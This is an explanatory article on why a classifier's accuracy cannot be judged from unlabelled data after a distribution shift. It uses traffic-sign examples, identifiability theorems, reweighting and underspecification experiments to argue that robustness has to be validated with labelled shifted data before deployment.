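# Judging the accuracy of machine-learning classifiers without labels after their data change, and why robustness must be validated before deployment

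## What does it mean to judge a classifier without labels after its data have changed?

A traffic-sign classifier is a program that assigns each picture of a road sign from a car's camera to one class on a fixed list, such as "speed limit 60" or "give way". Engineers build it from labelled pictures, where a label is the right answer for one picture, usually supplied by a person who looked at it. They keep some labelled pictures back to test the finished program. Suppose a classifier built on German photographs passes that test and goes into a car, which then drives through heavy snow or into Austria. The German photographs contained neither snow nor Austrian signs. The program still outputs a class for every sign, but nobody has labelled the new pictures to show which outputs are right.

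Accuracy is the share of inputs for which a classifier outputs the right label. In *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of photographs of 43 kinds of sign, and measured 97.97% accuracy on its test images. The network correctly classified 435 of the 450 test images of the 60 km/h sign. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) reached about 99.73% on the same benchmark. These are ordinary test scores, measured on labelled data held out from training but drawn from the same distribution. The distribution is how often each kind of picture and each label occur together. The 435 correct answers could be counted only because someone already knew that all 450 images showed a 60 km/h sign.

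Engineers no longer have that knowledge once the car leaves the factory. In *SafeML*, a proposal for monitoring classifiers in use, Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020) divide a classifier's life into two phases. The training phase covers everything engineers do with labelled data before deployment, including fitting, validating and testing the model. In the application phase, the classifier is in use and its inputs arrive without correct answers. They wrote that in this second phase it "cannot be assured" that the classifier will do as well as it did before.

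Labels are missing when a classifier is in use because a car that already had the right answer for each sign would not need the classifier. A manufacturer can record drives and pay people to label the pictures afterwards, but by then the car has already braked or failed to brake. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, call collecting fresh labels prohibitively expensive and slow, especially where conditions keep changing. For example, labels from October's roads are of limited help in January. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also addresses this scarcity, proposing a monitor that combines a small number of true labels with a model's predictions.

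Ordinary software often stops or raises a warning when it receives an input of the wrong type, but machine-learning systems tend to "fail silently", as Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) put it in *Failing Loudly*.

### Three ways in which the data can change

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of inputs and labels in training and their distribution in use. Researchers sort shifts by which part of the relation between an input *x* (here, a picture) and its label *y* stays fixed.

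In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given an input, *p*(*y*|*x*), does not. For example, when a sign classifier trained mostly on summer photographs is used in a wet autumn, dark and streaky pictures become common, but any given picture shows the same sign it would have shown in July. Garg and colleagues also require that every kind of input met in use was possible in the training data. Rain that was rare and becomes frequent meets this condition, but a sign design that could not have appeared in the training photographs does not.

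Label shift is the reverse case, in which the mix of classes changes but what each class looks like, *p*(*x*|*y*), does not. If a delivery van switches from town to motorway routes, its camera records fewer 30 km/h signs and more 120 km/h signs, but each kind of sign looks the same as before.

Concept shift means that the probability of a label given the same input changes. For example, a red ring around the number 50 means 50 kilometres per hour in Germany and 50 miles per hour in Britain. If the label is the speed limit in kilometres per hour, the correct label for the same picture is 50 in Germany and about 80 in Britain. Comparing the German and British pictures of the sign would not reveal this difference. Garg and colleagues proved that no method can work out accuracy from unlabelled data without some assumption about the kind of shift, and this example illustrates why.

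Real changes do not always fit one of these definitions. In *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021) took photographs of signs on Austrian motorways and replaced the drawing on each sign by computer. This gave them sets of images for 24 classes that differed only in the national design of the drawing, with even the simulated rain falling in the same pattern. Networks trained on the German drawings scored 98.85% on German test images and 82.03% on the current Austrian ones. This seems to be covariate shift, because the meaning of a drawing did not change between the two sets. But the Austrian drawings were absent from the training data, so the extra condition fails, and methods that rely on it are no longer justified.

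It would be safer to treat the three names as assumptions to be defended in each case. Much of the work on estimating accuracy without labels relies on one of them. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), such methods commonly assume that only the inputs have shifted while *p*(*y*|*x*) has stayed the same, and researchers have done little so far on cases where a changed population and faulty data occur together. An example of such a case would be a car that crosses a border with a dirty camera lens.

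### Three questions that people run together

Asking whether a classifier still works can mean asking at least three things: whether the data have changed, whether accuracy has fallen, or whether a particular change that has not happened yet would lower accuracy. Each question requires different evidence.

An engineer can check whether the data have changed without labels by running a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether a sample of training inputs and a sample of recent ones could have come from the same distribution. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) describes one way to do this for driving scenes, which is to train a separate classifier to tell which of two sets a scene came from and measure how much better than chance it does. The classifier did consistently better when the sets came from different regions than when they came from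 different weeks in one region, so geography changed those data more than time did. The comparison doesn't show whether a car drives worse in one region than in the other.

Rabanser and colleagues detected changes in data that turned out to be harmless. One experiment used COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects seen from all sides. They trained a classifier on views from 0 to 175 degrees and tested it on views from 180 to 355 degrees. Their tests correctly flagged the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. They also found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, although most people assume the split is random. The sixes in the two sets differ in slant and shape, with a *p*-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, meaning that chance alone would almost never produce so large a difference. This shift did no harm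 either. To judge whether it was harmful, though, Rabanser and colleagues had to assume a source of true labels for the most unusual-looking examples, which required far fewer labels than a full test.

Once labels exist, we can check whether accuracy has fallen by counting the classifier's errors and allowing for chance. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of a neural network for tabular data, classifies a shift as harmful if accuracy on 1,280 examples drops by more than about 4.8 percentage points, which is too much to attribute to chance. It classifies all other shifts as benign, including any that slightly raised accuracy, and seven of its shifts were benign. If a detector that looks only at the inputs sounds an alarm on those seven, it has detected a real change, but the alarm is false because the shifts are benign. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025)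 says that existing shift detectors in general are prone to false positives when the shift does not make the model worse.

Tests of traffic-sign systems show that the look of images can be a poor guide to accuracy. In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a system missed 0.52% of signs in clear weather, but only 0.34% in moderate rain and 0.27% in heavy snow. The paper's explanation is that cars go slower in bad weather, so the camera gets more frames of each sign. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) tested systems that do well on a benchmark's still images on the videos from which those images came. The systems lost 20 to 30 percentage points of mAP@50, a score that counts a sign as found when the program's box overlaps the true one by at least half. The roads and signs were the same, but the systems now had to cope with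 a continuous stream, with its motion blur and half-hidden signs.

Without labels, evaluators can only estimate whether a classifier's accuracy has fallen, by predicting its accuracy from the unlabelled inputs and the model's outputs. Such a label-free estimate can be useful, but it depends on the assumptions behind it. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) recommends its own estimator as an aid that "supports, but does not by itself guarantee, safe deployment".

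The remaining question is whether accuracy would survive a given change. Engineers can study this during training, while they still have labels. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, did so with a collection of over a million sign images from around the world. For each of several countries, they removed that country's own dataset and all images of the same region from other sources, trained a model on the rest, and tested it on labelled images from the missing country. On Germany, ResNet50, a standard network, scored 94.9%, and CLIP, a model that learns from images and text together, scored 94.3%. On Poland, ResNet50 scored 84.6% and CLIP scored 97.2%. The choice between these models would therefore make little difference to accuracy in Germany, but a difference of more than twelve points in Poland.

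### The principle

The principle at issue is that people should not trust a classifier's accuracy in the application phase, once its data have changed, unless someone validated its robustness to that kind of change before deployment. Validating robustness means measuring accuracy before deployment, on labeled data shifted in a stated way, and checking it against a stated requirement.

No single theorem or paper names this principle. It rests on results about what can be learned from unlabelled data, and on a limitation that *SafeML* acknowledges: some algorithms are robust to certain shifts, which makes distance from the training data a less reliable sign of trouble.

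The definition includes "shifted in a stated way" because a model can be robust to one change and not to another, so ResNet50's result in Germany is no evidence about Poland. It includes a requirement because a measurement alone doesn't establish whether a model is accurate enough. If a manufacturer had required 90% in every new country, ResNet50 would have passed in Germany and failed in Poland, where it scored 84.6%. Without a written requirement, someone may find 84.6% acceptable on the day. A sensible requirement may also weigh errors by their consequences. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) grades confusions between signs on a scale from 0 to 2. Mistaking a pedestrian crossing for a school crossing counts as 0, since the driver should slow down for both. Reading a speed limit of 30 as 80 counts as 2, because it may cause a serious accident.

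Training a model with methods meant to make it robust does not show that it is robust. Maletzky and colleagues trained their networks on images altered by ten kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and rain, and by reductions in resolution that imitated distance. The networks coped with corrupted pictures of the drawings they had learned, but they still lost almost 17 points when the drawings changed. Only the labelled test on Austrian images revealed this loss. Conversely, the classifier in the COIL-100 experiment handled the unseen side of each object without any special training for it.

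Monitoring still has a use under this principle. Farhad and colleagues, who work on monitoring, expect a safety argument for a system that uses machine learning to combine measures from development with measures at runtime, and they describe their own method as one building block among others.

Finally, "do not trust" means that nobody has shown the accuracy to be good enough, though it may be excellent. *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (2026) states that its results, from a test with ten classes of sign on a generated dataset, do not establish performance across all regions, cameras and weather conditions. That does not mean the system will fail in fog. But testing under new conditions can reveal serious failures, even when a classifier still does well overall. On the Austrian drawings, the German-trained networks still recognised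 most of the 24 signs correctly most of the time, but their accuracy on the sign for trucks with trailers was 1.13%.

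## Why can unlabelled data not show accuracy by themselves?

The problem arises even for a classifier that uses a single yes/no feature. Suppose it sorts pictures of road signs into speed limits (class 1) and all other signs (class 0), and outputs "speed limit" whenever it detects a red ring. Of 1,000 labelled test pictures, half show speed limits. The classifier detects a ring on 90% of the speed limits and on 40% of the other signs, since many prohibition signs also have one. It gets 450 speed limits and 300 other signs right, so its accuracy is 75%. It detects a ring in 65% of all the pictures.

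After deployment, the classifier finds a ring in 80% of pictures. The engineers can be sure that something has changed, but whether the classifier's accuracy has risen or fallen depends on what changed.

Under label shift, speed limits have become more common but look the same as before. If *p* is their new share, then 0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) must equal 0.8, so *p* is 80%. The classifier is still right on 90% of speed limits and 60% of other signs, and its accuracy has therefore risen to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84%.

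Under covariate shift, pictures with rings have become more common, but a picture with a ring is just as likely to show a speed limit as it was in the test. In the test, 450 of the 650 pictures with a ring showed speed limits (69.2%), and 300 of the 350 without one showed other signs (85.7%). Since 80% of the new pictures have rings, accuracy has fallen to 0.8 × 0.692 + 0.2 × 0.857, or about 72.5%.

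| Out of 1,000 pictures | Labelled test | In use, under label shift | In use, under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, speed limit | 450 | 720 | 554 |
| Ring, other sign | 200 | 80 | 246 |
| No ring, speed limit | 50 | 80 | 29 |
| No ring, other sign | 300 | 120 | 171 |
| Correct outputs | 750 | 840 | 725 |

In use, the engineers can see only that 800 pictures have a ring and 200 do not, which is true in both of the right-hand columns. If they assume nothing about the shift, the range of possible accuracies is even wider, from 0% to 100%. The accuracy would be 100% if every sign with a ring were a speed limit and every sign without one were something else, and 0% if the reverse were true. Another million unlabelled pictures would give a more precise estimate of the share with a ring, now 80%, but would not narrow that range.

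The classifier's confidence scores and internal activity do not help either. A fixed program computes them from the picture, so they contain no information about the label beyond what is in the picture. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) applies the same reasoning to monitoring: after a concept shift that leaves the mix of inputs unchanged, an alarm computed from the inputs will go off no more often than before.

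### The identifiability result

Garg and colleagues proved the general version. They assume that the evaluator knows exactly the labelled training distribution, *p*ₛ(*x*, *y*), and the distribution of inputs in use, *p*ₜ(*x*), which is far more than anyone knows in practice. (The subscripts stand for "source" and "target", the usual names for the old and the new data.) A quantity is identifiable if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about the shift, leaves only one possible value for it. Their Proposition 1 is that accuracy on the new data is identifiable if and only if *p*ₜ(*y*|*x*), the probability of each label given each input in use, is uniquely determined.

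If only one *p*ₜ(*y*|*x*) is possible, the evaluator can use it to calculate, for each new input, the probability that the classifier's output is correct, then average these probabilities to estimate accuracy.

For the other direction, suppose that two versions of *p*ₜ(*y*|*x*), A and B, remain possible. A classifier could output class 0 wherever class 1 is more probable under A than under B, and class 1 wherever class 1 is less probable under A. On every input where the versions differ, this classifier is more likely to be wrong if A is true than if B is true. Its accuracy is therefore lower under A than under B, and both values are consistent with what the evaluator knows.

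The proposition is about methods that must work for any classifier, because its proof relies on a classifier chosen for the purpose. For a particular classifier, the two assumptions may give the same accuracy. If the ring detector found rings on 90% of speed limits and only 10% of other signs, its accuracy would be 90% under both label shift and covariate shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate their result with two classes whose inputs follow bell curves of equal width, and they state that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier. That claim is too strong, since a cut midway between two equally common bell curves gives the same error under both. The impossibility result still holds, because it requires only one classifier with two possible accuracies.

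Anyone who knew *p*ₜ(*y*|*x*) could also build the best possible classifier for the new data by always choosing the most probable label. Garg and colleagues conclude that working out accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier. This is perhaps surprising, because evaluating an existing classifier sounds much easier than learning the new task.

Therefore, no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. For the ring detector, a method receives the same data in both right-hand columns of the table, so it returns the same number. If it returns 84%, it is wrong under covariate shift, and if it returns 72.5%, it is wrong under label shift.

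A weaker assumption is that the shift is covariate shift, label shift or some blend of the two. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, examines a family of this sort, called factorizable joint shift. The new probability of an input and label together is the old one multiplied by a factor that depends only on the input and a factor that depends only on the label. Covariate shift and label shift are both special cases. Unlabelled data do not identify which member of the family has occurred, and Tasche finds the family unsuitable even for estimating the new class shares without further constraints. For the ring detector, the family would allow any accuracy from just over 20% to about 84.5%.

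Other broad families become identifiable under other conditions. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) proves this for a model broader than label shift, under conditions that include every class still occurring in use. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) gives conditions that it describes as milder and easier to verify than the usual requirement that old and new inputs overlap. Both results are consistent with Proposition 1, because their conditions narrow *p*ₜ(*y*|*x*) down to one possibility.

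Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption. If the ring detector found rings in 95% of pictures, pure label shift would be impossible, because even a road with only speed-limit signs would produce just 90%. But the observed 80% does not confirm label shift, and covariate shift is compatible with any percentage.

### Reweighting the labelled data

Engineers who know which kind of shift has occurred can estimate the classifier's accuracy on the new data by counting some of the old labelled pictures more heavily than others, a method called importance weighting. Under covariate shift, each labelled picture gets the weight *p*ₜ(*x*)/*p*ₛ(*x*), which is how common that kind of input is now divided by how common it was before. Pictures with a ring went from 65% to 80% of the total, so each counts as 0.80/0.65 = 1.23 pictures, and each picture without a ring counts as 0.20/0.35 = 0.57.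 The classifier was right on 450 pictures with a ring and 300 without one, so its weighted total is about 725 correct out of 1,000, as in the table.

Under label shift the weight is *p*ₜ(*y*)/*p*ₛ(*y*). Speed limits rose from 50% to 80% of the signs, so each counts 1.6 times. Other signs fell from 50% to 20%, so each counts 0.4 times. With these weights, the correct outputs add up to 840. Nobody observes the new class shares, so engineers infer them from the unlabelled inputs, using an equation like the one for *p* above. That works only if the classes look different. If 60% of both kinds of sign had a ring, every mix of the two would produce rings in 60% of pictures, and the equation would have no unique solution. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves a version of this method for populations with groups whose class shares change separately. Within each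 group, the classifier's error rate on each class carries over from the labelled data, and the unlabelled data supply everything else.

The weights for covariate shift are ratios, so they can become very large when the denominator is small. Suppose that one of 10,000 labelled pictures shows a sign plastered with snow, but 10% of pictures in use do. That one picture gets a weight of 1,000, so whether the classifier got it right changes the estimated accuracy by ten percentage points. If no labelled picture shows snow, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero, and reweighting gives no information about the snowy tenth of the new data. Even if accuracy on the rest were exactly 72.5%, overall accuracy could be anywhere from about 65% to about 75%.

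According to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), this lack of coverage is typical of many high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning. Photographs, with their thousands of pixel values, are a clear example. Missing coverage even undermines the question of whether a concept shift has occurred. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure of concept shift is ill-defined when the old and new inputs have different ranges, and that nobody can estimate it. If the training data contained no snowy signs, there is no old *p*(*y*|*x*) for snowy signs to compare with the new one.

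One way round this is to describe the inputs more coarsely. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* explains how evaluators can estimate weights from "slices" of the data that capture the shifts relevant to the model's errors, instead of from all features. For road signs, the slices might be combinations of weather, time of day and type of road. The resulting estimate is right if the classifier is as accurate within each slice, such as rainy motorways at night, as it was before the data changed, but checking this requires labels for the new data in each slice.

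Garg and colleagues also extend their formulas to any summary of the input that keeps all the information relevant to the label. This could help with redesigned signs if the summary recorded what a sign depicts and ignored how the artist drew it. But Tasche points out that this requirement generally rules out simple ways of reducing the input, and an engineer who had such a summary would already have solved most of the recognition problem.

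When the conditions hold, reweighting and related methods can achieve a good deal. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) proves that, under covariate shift and several other conditions, one can work out a model's error on a new population before deployment, even if only a selected part of the old data has labels. A bank, for instance, learns whether people repay only if it lent to them.

### Learning from old labels and new inputs

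Theorists also study unsupervised domain adaptation, the problem of whether an algorithm can learn an accurate classifier for the new data from labelled old data and unlabelled new data. This problem is related to accuracy estimation because an algorithm that could reliably estimate accuracy without labels could try many classifiers and keep the best.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the inputs are evenly spaced points along a line. The training data occupy the odd-numbered points and all have label 0, while the new data occupy the even-numbered points and all have label 1. Covariate shift holds because no point changes its label. The two sets of inputs also look almost the same, since any stretch of the line contains nearly equal shares of both. Yet a learner that can cut the line only once and does well on the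 training data will output 0 almost everywhere, so it will be wrong on almost all the new data.

The assumption of covariate shift is therefore very weak when the same input never occurs twice. Two photographs of one sign almost never match pixel for pixel, so anyone who assumes covariate shift for photographs also assumes, without saying so, that similar-looking pictures have the same label.

Ben-David and colleagues also proved that covariate shift does not guarantee success when combined with only one of two further assumptions. The first is that the old and new inputs are similar, and the second is that some single simple classifier does well on both sets of data. In either case, for any learning algorithm, the new data can be labelled so that the algorithm has an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half. The two assumptions together are sufficient, even without covariate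 shift.

They also show that reweighting during training can raise or lower accuracy. In one version of their example, the labelled inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else, and all the new inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The learner must output 1 below some cut and 0 above it. Without reweighting, it puts the cut at 0.7 and outputs 0 for all the new inputs. With reweighting, it moves the cut to 1 and outputs 1 for all of them. The learner has the same data whether the new labels are 0 or 1, but reweighting reduces the error from 100% to zero if they are 1, as the old labels were in that range, and raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0.

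The standard upper bound on error in this literature contains the missing piece of information as a separate term. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives it in this form:

error in use ≤ error in training + discrepancy + λ

The discrepancy is the largest increase, from old inputs to new, in how often the classifier disagrees with any one rule in a chosen set. Estimating it requires no new labels. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of old-data error and new-data error that any one rule in the set achieves. Stavropoulos notes that one generally cannot estimate λ without labels from the new data.

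If the set contains the four possible rules for the ring detector (follow the ring, do the opposite, always answer "speed limit", and never answer it), the training error is 25% and the discrepancy is 15%, whatever the new labels are. But λ is 41% under label shift, about 52% under covariate shift, and 70% when every output is wrong. The two terms that can be estimated add up to only 40%, even though the true error might be 100%. The full bound is safe but very loose. Under label shift it is 81%, while the true error is 16%. Stavropoulos tightens the bound by changing the training objective, which removes the training-error term but not λ.

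An algorithm can do more if it is allowed to reject the new data. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) studies algorithms that take labelled old data and unlabelled new inputs, then either output a classifier or reject the new data. If the algorithm accepts, the classifier must, with high probability, have low error on the new data. If the old and new inputs have the same distribution, the algorithm must accept with high probability, which rules out algorithms that always reject. One of the paper's methods compares the averages of the input coordinates, and of products of those coordinates, between the old and new inputs. It rejects the new data if any of these averages differ too much, and otherwise fits a polynomial to the labelled data.

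This guarantee needs no assumption about how the new inputs are distributed, but it does need one about the labels. The simplest setting assumes that a single rule from a known class labels both the old and the new data without error. In the general setting, the error bound grows with λ, and the paper proves that no algorithm of this kind can avoid that. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks, still without assumptions about the new inputs.

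Computation is also an obstacle. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that deciding whether to reject a whole batch of new data is essentially as hard as deciding which individual inputs to reject. Efficient algorithms therefore probably do not exist even for rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary, unless the training data follow a convenient distribution. For these rules, they got round the obstacle by letting the learner request labels for training inputs of its choice before it saw any new data, but the labels still had to follow the same rule in the training data and the new data.

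A classifier might also give several answers at once to cover every possibility. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) constructs two situations with the same labelled old data and the same new inputs. In one, a certain class occurs in only one region of the inputs, and in the other it also occurs in a second region. A classifier that has to include the true answer often enough in both situations must keep listing that class in the second region, which makes its answers needlessly long if the class never occurs there. More unlabelled inputs do not solve this problem, though an assumption that links the old labels to the new ones can.

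### Are real shifts milder than this?

Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, object that the theory concentrates on worst cases. An example of a worst case is a country where every sign with a red ring is something other than a speed limit, which no driver expects to encounter. The paper notes that many models appear to work well on data quite different from their training data, yet the usual bounds rarely guarantee high accuracy there.

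Their alternative is to assume that the old and new data match when described in the right way, and that the right description is on a known list. They illustrate this with points on a plane, where the learner knows that either the horizontal or the vertical position is enough to classify every point, but not which. Sometimes the learner can choose using the labelled old data, because only the vertical position separates the old classes. Sometimes both positions separate the old classes, but the new points lie close to the old ones only in their vertical position, so the learner can choose by adding unlabelled new data. In other cases the data are completely symmetrical, so the two descriptions give conflicting labels and the learner needs labelled new data to choose between them.

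Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, analyse the average case instead of the worst case. Their learner is given the probability of each combination of old inputs, new inputs and labelling rule, so rare, difficult combinations have little effect on its expected error. They derive the best possible learner and a lower bound on its error, which depends on how uncertain the new labels remain after the learner receives the data. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, also found settings in which unlabelled new data provably help and can replace most of the labels. But they proved that, even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows.

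Experiments give the objection some support. Garg and colleagues' estimator, Average Thresholded Confidence, predicted accuracy well on many benchmark shifts, although their theorem implies that it must fail on some other shifts.

The objection is a good answer to anyone who concludes from these theorems that accuracy usually falls sharply. It gives much less reason to trust a particular estimate, because "this shift is mild" is a claim about *p*ₜ(*y*|*x*), which unlabelled data do not determine. Bhattacharjee and colleagues need the right description to be on their list, and Dong and colleagues need to know which shifts are probable. Even an ordinary shift can matter. The ring detector's move from 65% to 80% is not extreme, and both explanations for it are standard, but a manufacturer that required 80% accuracy would pass the classifier under one and fail it under the other.

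Background knowledge can support an assumption about the type of shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls covariate shift the natural assumption when we believe that the inputs cause the labels. With road signs, the label causes the input, because an authority chooses a sign and a camera then records what it looks like. That favours label shift, as long as the signs and the camera stay the same. The argument fails at the Austrian border, where the drawings on the signs change. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) says that nearly all of its own assumptions are untestable without labelled data from the new setting, which makes knowledge of the plausible shifts critical.

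Labels provide more direct evidence. In the ring example, 90% of signs with a ring are speed limits under label shift, compared with 69% under covariate shift, so a fairly small labelled sample of these signs from the new roads would distinguish between the two explanations. Engineers who know which roads the car will use can collect that sample before they sell the car.

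## Why does a good test score not show robustness?

Before they sell the car, engineers always have one labelled sample, the pictures they held back for the ordinary test. A high score on those pictures does not show that the classifier will cope with other roads, because classifiers can reach the same score in different ways, some of which stop working when the data change.

Suppose every 30 km/h sign in the training photographs stands in a town street and every 120 km/h sign beside a motorway. One classifier uses the number on the sign, and another relies on whether there are houses in the background. Both get 99% on the held-out photographs, because the backgrounds follow the same pattern, so the score gives no reason to prefer either classifier. When a car reaches motorway roadworks with a 30 km/h limit, the classifier that relies on houses outputs 120.

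In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If those models behave differently on other data, choosing between them takes knowledge that the training data do not contain. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) note that this knowledge depends on the task. A bird classifier should use shape and ignore the background, for example, while colour is a sensible cue for traffic signs. They conclude that one cannot use ordinary accuracy to select a model for shifted data without further assumptions.

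A simple epidemic model shows how underspecification arises even when the model is exactly right. In the version D'Amour and colleagues use, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for *D* days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. The rate is 0.2 a day both with β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and with β = 0.45 and *D* = 4, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and only about 12% with the second. In the paper's simulations, some forecasts that fitted the same early data had peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. The starting value of *D* in the fitting procedure determined which forecast it produced.

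Models can also fail in use because the wrong feature helps them predict the labels in their training data. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink carries information about the doctor's judgement that may not be visible in the lesion, so a model has to use it to get the best possible test score. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a model for detecting collapsed lungs relied on the chest tubes that doctors insert after making the diagnosis. D'Amour and colleagues argue that if such features were the only problem, identically trained models would all have the same defects. They tested this by training the same model many times.

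### Fifty networks that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. The researchers also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already been trained on about 300 million images, varying only the seed and the starting values in the final round of training on ImageNet. They measured the accuracy of every copy on ordinary test images, on versions of those images with heavy artificial corruption, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in percentage points.

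| Labelled test | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies score almost the same on the ordinary test, but the standard deviation of their scores is more than 20 times as large on pixelated images. If those scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about 11 points apart. The ordinary score did not help identify the copies that did better on corrupted images, since its correlation with accuracy on each kind of corruption was too weak to distinguish from zero. Accuracy on one kind of corruption did not predict accuracy on another either.

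Most of the loss of accuracy has nothing to do with the seed, though. The average copy loses 56 points on pixelated images, and every copy falls below 50% accuracy. On ObjectNet the copies have nearly the same accuracy, so an engineer could test one to estimate the accuracy of the others. But their errors differ. Two copies of ResNet-50 give different answers for 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with about 25% of ordinary test images from the same classes.

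The experiments on medical models are closer to real use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test. The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test, but the extra variation was hard to explain by chance even after allowing for this difference (*p* = 0.007). Two of the copies also had nearly identical calibration (how well a model's stated probabilities match how often the disease is present) on all four familiar cameras, but clearly different calibration on the new one. A similar experiment with skin conditions gave weaker results. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but this was hard to explain by chance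 for only one type, and D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

Underspecification also occurs outside neural networks, for example in polygenic risk scores. A polygenic risk score is a weighted sum of a person's genetic variants that predicts a trait, in this case pressure inside the eye. People tend to inherit certain variants together, so researchers group them into clusters and use one variant from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores that differed in which variants represented the clusters. All of them did about equally well on British participants in UK Biobank, a large medical database, but their performance on non-British participants varied far more. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was 0.135, where 1 means the same order in both groups and 0 means no relation. The variants picked by a popular software tool did slightly better than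 most on the British participants, but no better than the rest on the non-British participants.

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) found the same ambiguity without any change in the data. Its models predicted ten-year survival for 85,432 patients treated for prostate cancer. Doctors expect predicted survival to fall, or at least not rise, as the cancer's stage increases and everything else stays the same. Two common kinds of model performed well but violated this expectation in different ways. When the researchers constrained a model to meet this expectation, its performance did not get worse. Ordinary training had therefore failed to find a more plausible model with an equally good score.

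The choice of seed also affects comparisons between models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) includes variation between seeds in a statistical analysis of medical-imaging papers, and finds that researchers then need stronger evidence to claim that one model beats another. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) works out the smallest stress test that would distinguish two candidate models that fit the same data.

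### When the ordinary score does predict accuracy

However, there is good evidence that accuracy on ordinary test data often predicts accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted test data against its accuracy on ordinary test data. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a line. Among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, *R*² (the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for) was 0.997 for a newly collected version of the test set. It was 0.990 for artificial fog, and 0.984 for satellite images taken in later years than the training images. Changing the type of model, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along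 the line but hardly ever off it.

The line is straight only after a transformation called the probit, which replaces each accuracy with the point that has that share of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2.

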